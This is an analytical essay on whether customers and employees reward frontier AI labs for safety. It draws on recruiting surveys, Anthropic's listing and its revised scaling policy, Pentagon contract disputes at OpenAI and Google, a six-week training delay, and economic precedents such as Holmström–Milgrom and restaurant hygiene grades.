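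Younger computer scientists give ethics even less weight. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States ranked six considerations in a job. Pay came first and ethical concerns came last, behind location and workplace culture. Forty-eight percent had no concern about their work being used for military purposes.

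When people had ethical concerns, Abdalla and colleagues then told them about relevant conduct at companies they had applied to. Only 55% said this made them less likely to apply for jobs there. Among the rest, some said that prestige and pay mattered more, some that every large company does similar things, and some that someone else would take the job if they refused it. That last argument resembles the free-rider problem that customers face, but it is weaker for a leading AI researcher, who is much harder to replace than a new graduate.

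About 30% of the students were concerned about military use of their work, but they estimated that only 17% of people in their field felt the same. If researchers make the same mistake, a few public resignations could encourage others by showing them that they are not alone.

These students were looking for work in a bad market, and several wrote that they would take almost any job. Leading AI researchers can choose between employers, so they can be more selective. No public survey of researchers at the frontier labs seems to cover which of the other labs they would refuse to join, or how much more pay would change their minds.

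### Whether Anthropic's staff gave up pay

Dario Amodei has written that many of Anthropic's thousands of recruits joined because of some responsible practice at the company. In mid-2025 he also said that Meta had hired away fewer people from Anthropic than from other labs, and that Anthropic would not raise individual salaries to match Meta's offers. If people turned down much higher pay to stay at a lab they considered more careful, they would be rewarding it for safety.

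But staying turned out to be extremely profitable. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025. After its listing in November 2026, it was worth $1.35 trillion, according to Fore (2026) in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*. Even allowing for new shares, each existing share probably gained more than tenfold. If the shares rose tenfold, a researcher who held $5 million of them in 2025 and turned down $50 million from Meta made about as much by staying. Nobody could be sure of such a gain in 2025, but many employees probably hoped for it.

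Fore reports that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the listing price. That average is much higher than a typical recent recruit's stake because an estimated 598 employees other than the founders had more than $100 million each. Employees who leave usually give up shares they have not yet earned, so the expected listing could by itself explain much of Anthropic's low departure rate in 2025.

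Anthropic also seems to worry about why people join. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. One applicant recalled an interviewer asking how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Someone else wrote on an anonymous forum that they had admitted they would be unhappy, and that the interviewer did not seem to like the answer.

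The question may put off some people who only want money, but candidates can easily guess the right answer, and some pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. This is a reason to be careful with what recruits say about their motives, including to Amodei. Anthropic does not negotiate its offers, so any pay discount would have to apply to everyone in the same role.

There is no good evidence on whether researchers accept less pay at labs with a reputation for safety. OpenAI, whose reputation for safety is weaker, has paid some top researchers more than $10 million a year and reportedly offered others $20 million or more in extra shares to stay. Those sums might partly compensate people for working at a lab they consider less careful, but they might equally reflect how much the company stood to lose if those people left.

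### Data that would isolate a safety effect

Anthropic's listing gave its shares a public price, which makes it easier to compare the competing job offers a person receives, as Stern did with biologists. It will also show whether employees stay once they can sell their shares. If departures remain low among employees who have already earned most of their stock, money will be a less convincing explanation for why they stay.

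Another approach is to compare people within a single lab. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development. Its safety researchers and its other researchers held the same kind of shares in the same successful company, but the safety researchers probably cared more about the pledge. Suppose, with invented figures, that yearly departures rose from 5% to 9% among safety researchers and from 7% to 8% among the others. The three-percentage-point difference between these increases would be a rough estimate of the effect of the weaker pledge. It would be less reliable if rivals had started recruiting safety researchers more aggressively at the same time.

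Google's Pentagon agreement of April 2026 allows a similar test, based on where people went. Someone who left DeepMind over the agreement probably would not join OpenAI, which had signed a similar one, but someone who left because of delayed models might. If the agreement drove many people out, the share of DeepMind's leavers going to OpenAI should have fallen after April, while the share going to Anthropic or leaving the industry rose. Zeki could check this with the data it already collects, but it would need the dates when people resigned. Because of the waiting periods in DeepMind's contracts, some who resigned in April 2026 may not start at a rival until the spring of 2027.

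A lab could also run an experiment by sending an independent assessment of its safety practices, good or bad, to a random half of the people it offers jobs, then comparing the two halves' acceptance rates. This would show whether safety information changes people's decisions, regardless of what else makes the lab attractive. The lab would need to be large, because even with 500 offers in each group and an acceptance rate of around 80%, a difference smaller than about five percentage points could easily be due to chance.

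## Whether the reward changes how labs behave

The last of the six premises is that a lab responds to customers and staff by becoming safer. It could instead put more effort into looking safe, or decide that the reward is too small to justify being careful.

### Rewarding what people can see

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Teaching was one of their examples. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they will spend more time on what the tests cover and less on encouraging curiosity. An employer who cares about both may do better to pay a flat salary.

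A frontier lab is in a similar position to the teacher. Customers and job-seekers can see its reports, pledges and advertisements, but not how well it guards its models against theft or how closely it monitors the models it uses internally.

As an invented example, suppose a lab has 100 safety staff, each doing either visible or hidden work. Each kind of work produces safety equal to the square root of the number of people doing it, so the first few people add the most. A lab that values both kinds equally will split its staff evenly. Then customers start to reward visible work, which doubles its value to the lab.

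| Situation | Staff on visible work | Staff on hidden work | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| Reward, same number of staff | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| Reward, 25 more staff | 100 | 25 | 15.0 |

With the same number of staff, the reward lowers total safety by 5% because the lab shifts towards visible work, although the lab looks safer. If the reward also leads the lab to hire 25 more people, total safety rises by 6%. The lab would have to hire about 11 more people to offset the shift.

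Safety-washing is the extreme case, in which the visible work, such as advertising, adds nothing to safety. Safety would then depend only on the hidden work, and moving 30 people out of hidden work would reduce safety by 37%.

The problem is smaller when visible work requires or encourages hidden work. A lab has to test a model before it can honestly report the results. Anthropic (2026) says its published policy on catastrophic risks pushed it to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons.

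The chemical industry offers a less encouraging precedent. After the Bhopal gas disaster of 1984, American chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care, in which members promised to improve their safety and environmental practices. In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than other companies. The programme had no explicit penalties for members who broke their promises.

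### Leaving or complaining

People who dislike what an organisation does can leave it, or stay and press it to change. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in a 1970 book. He had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who minded most switched to road transport, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain. The state made up for the lost income.

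In a 2022 model of firms that harm outsiders, Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared exit, where customers boycott a firm or investors sell their shares, with voice, where shareholders vote on what the firm does. In the model, if most investors care even slightly about other people, voice leads to the best outcome for society and exit does not. If most investors are selfish, exit works better than voice but usually still falls short of the best outcome.

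Shareholder voting works better than a boycott because shareholders split the cost of a decision. Suppose a safeguard would cost a firm $50 million and spare the public $80 million in harm. Someone with 0.001% of the shares would lose $500, while everyone else together would gain about $30 million. A shareholder who values a dollar for someone else at one ten-thousandth of a dollar of their own would value that gain at $3,000, more than their $500 loss, and would vote for the safeguard. A customer who joins a boycott bears the full burden of switching and has only a small effect on the firm.

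Shareholder voting is of limited use at some of the labs. In 2025, founders held most of the votes at Meta and Google's parent company, so other shareholders could not outvote them. Employees have no vote as employees, so they must rely on argument, petitions and threats to resign.

When a cautious researcher moves to a more careful lab, the lab they leave may become more dangerous. Suppose each safety reviewer has an independent 20% chance of noticing a serious flaw before a model's release, and three reviewers move from a careless lab to a careful one.

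| | Reviewers before | Chance of missing the flaw | Reviewers after | Chance of missing the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful lab | 20 | 1.2% | 23 | 0.6% |
| Careless lab | 5 | 33% | 2 | 64% |

The careful lab gains very little, while the careless lab becomes almost twice as likely to miss the flaw. If an accident at either lab would hurt the same people, the move has made them less safe.

But the example assumes that the careless lab's managers listen to their safety reviewers. If the managers ignore them, little is lost when the reviewers leave. The departures might also frighten the managers into being more careful. Losing people who make models more capable could slow the lab down, so its best engineers may do more good by leaving than its safety reviewers would.

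### OpenAI's amended contract

OpenAI responded to the backlash over its Pentagon agreement by working out additional wording with the department within three days of announcing the deal. Mills reports that Sam Altman had asked for the change and that the two sides had not yet formally signed it.

The original contract ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". Mills points out that this left the department free to use location records, browsing histories and financial data bought from brokers. The new wording prohibits deliberate tracking or surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use its services without a new agreement.

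Critics thought the new wording still left large gaps. The digital-rights group EFF objected to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" because the government has long maintained that it collects Americans' messages only incidentally while monitoring foreigners. The published additions also did not strengthen the limit on autonomous weapons, which applies only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stand today, so a later change in policy would not weaken the limit.

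The amendment is good evidence that a backlash can change a lab's behavior, but not that customers can do it alone. Employees and the press were objecting at the same time, and Altman told staff that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The change also seems to have been a small concession, since a Pentagon official insisted that the dispute had never been about mass surveillance. Although the new promise is public, customers cannot see whether the department keeps it.

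### What Google's employees won and lost

Google's employees won a larger concession in 2018. Thousands signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

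Amazon and Microsoft then took over the drone work, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). The protest changed Google's behavior, but probably did much less for the people under drone surveillance. Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025, less than seven years later.

Staff at Google and OpenAI tried again during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Nearly 900 signed a letter asking their companies to refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for "autonomously killing people without human oversight" (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). More than 30, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also supported Anthropic in a court filing. OpenAI made its agreement with the Pentagon anyway, though it said it had kept both limits.

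On April 27 more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked their chief executive to reject classified military work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that day, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

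Google's terms seem weaker than OpenAI's. Google's contract does not let it "control or veto" lawful government decisions about operations, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Fortune that Google would also have to remove safeguards that blocked a lawful use, and that its contract lacked OpenAI's guarantee on surveillance. OpenAI has published less of its contract, so the comparison is uncertain. Yet Google's deal drew less public attention than OpenAI's. If Bullock is right, customers mainly punished the lab whose deal got the most publicity, even though Google accepted weaker terms.

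Several things had changed since 2018. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Fortune that layoffs had weakened staff, and that Google had closed many of the mailing lists they had organised through. Google could point out that its rivals had accepted similar terms, and that the government had punished Anthropic for refusing. Fewer employees may also have objected, since the 2026 letter eventually drew around a thousand signatures, compared with thousands in 2018.

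Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, found similar patterns in 43 disputes over the use of AI. Organisations denied harm, restricted protest, or made concessions that gave them more time. Success was often "partial, reversible, or limited in scope". Pi and colleagues advise campaigners to keep up the pressure after an organisation gives in, because carrying out the promise is a separate stage. The researchers selected well-documented disputes, so their findings are a better guide to tactics than to how often protests succeed.

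### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, set out danger levels for its models and the safeguards each level would require. The company committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Version 3 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), released on February 24, dropped that commitment.

Williams and Freund list other changes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry have security strong enough to stop states from stealing its models, but no longer promises to provide it alone. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to report regularly on overall risk, publish a list of safety goals, and try to match any rival's better safeguards if the cost is similar. The old pledge was weaker than many people thought, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a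 competitor was going ahead without equivalent ones.

Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. It argued that a lab that paused alone would fall behind and that less careful labs might take the lead. Anthropic has sold itself on safety more than its rivals have, so it should have had the most to gain from keeping the promise. It evidently did not expect customers and staff to make up for what it would lose in a long pause.

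Williams and Freund describe a second problem with the old policy, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a danger level. Declaring it could force the company to add expensive safeguards or pause. This is another version of the multitask problem, because a strict public promise can make a lab less honest about the measurements that trigger it.

Customers barely reacted to the change, and no prominent researcher seems to have resigned over it. But Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers felt Anthropic had broken its word. Williams and Freund were also critical at first, but decided it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it would not keep.

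The history of the policy gives some support to the idea of a race to the top. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and that some companies added filters against biological weapons. Filters are a real safeguard, whereas publishing a framework takes little effort. Williams and Freund worry that other labs could now cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own promises.

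### A six-week delay

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The statement committed its supporters to very little and, unlike the letters about military work, made no demand of the signers' own employers. Anthropic endorsed it, and Dario Amodei and several co-founders signed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

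In September, after the letter, Amodei called for slower progress, and Anthropic has since begun working with outside evaluators whose access is much like an employee's. Amodei says a White House accord has advocated similar steps across the industry. The letter may have contributed, or its signers, Amodei and the White House may all have been reacting to the same rapid advances in AI.

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed training its next model. Pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, moved from November to January. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wrote that the company wanted better security and alignment first and that no incident had prompted the decision, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. He called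 a six-week delay "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that this estimate is probably slightly too low. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses each new model for AI research. Lifland estimates that if the wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

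*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. It uses the AI Futures Project's model, so it is not an independent check. All these estimates measure only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model harder to steal or better aligned, risk could fall by more than a delay of two or three days would suggest.

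Anthropic's reputation may have made the delay affordable. The company took in about $127 million a day in the second quarter of 2026. If the delay costs it a hypothetical 2% of revenue for six weeks, it will lose about $107 million. Anthropic could easily bear that loss and might recover some of it through recruitment, since its staff and many of its customers like the idea of a careful lab.

The delay can also be read as a sign that the market's reward is too small, because Amodei used the same essay to ask for binding rules. He wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and to let the government block dangerous training. He would have less need of such laws if customers and staff already rewarded labs enough for being careful. A lab might also want rules because they would hold back its rivals, and Amodei acknowledges that people have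 accused Anthropic of seeking regulation for its own benefit.

Both readings could be right, for delays of different lengths. A lab with a lead of a few months can wait six weeks and still be ahead. But Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. That is about nine to 17 times as long as this delay, and Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Few customers are likely to stay with a lab that falls a year behind its rivals, even if they admire its caution. If other labs began delaying their own models to match Anthropic, that would be good evidence for the race to the top.

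### Grades in restaurant windows

Restaurant hygiene grades are the standard example of regulation strengthening market pressure. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced A, B and C grades for restaurants to display in their windows. In 2003 the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that hygiene scores had risen and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by 20%. Much of the penalty for a poor inspection came from diners, who used the grades to choose cleaner restaurants.

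The health result has not held up. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader showed that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grades were introduced. Illness then fell by a similar amount in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. The grades may have improved scores and changed where people ate without reducing illness.

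The scores were also suspicious. After grading began, unusually many restaurants scored just above 90, the minimum for an A. Some may have made small improvements to earn an A, but inspectors may also have been generous in borderline cases. If restaurant grades can mislead people even though inspectors can enter the kitchen, grades based mainly on what AI labs publish are even less reliable.

An inspector inside a lab could examine work that outsiders can't see, such as how the lab protects its models from theft. Amodei's proposal for evaluators with employee-like access would therefore reduce the multitask problem more than another published report would. The evaluators would still need to be free to publish bad news, and the lab would still have a reason to put its best people on whatever they check.

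Market pressure can also help produce regulation. Williams and Freund say that voluntary frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic adopted its framework partly hoping this would happen. But a lab can also use voluntary promises to persuade politicians that a law is unnecessary, and customers who believe a careful lab is handling the problem may put less pressure on politicians. No one seems to have measured well which effect is larger for AI.

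Los Angeles relied on inspectors as well as diners. Inspectors could close a restaurant that was an immediate danger to health, which protected people who had not looked at the grade. A government with the power to block a dangerous model could similarly protect people who have never chosen an AI lab.
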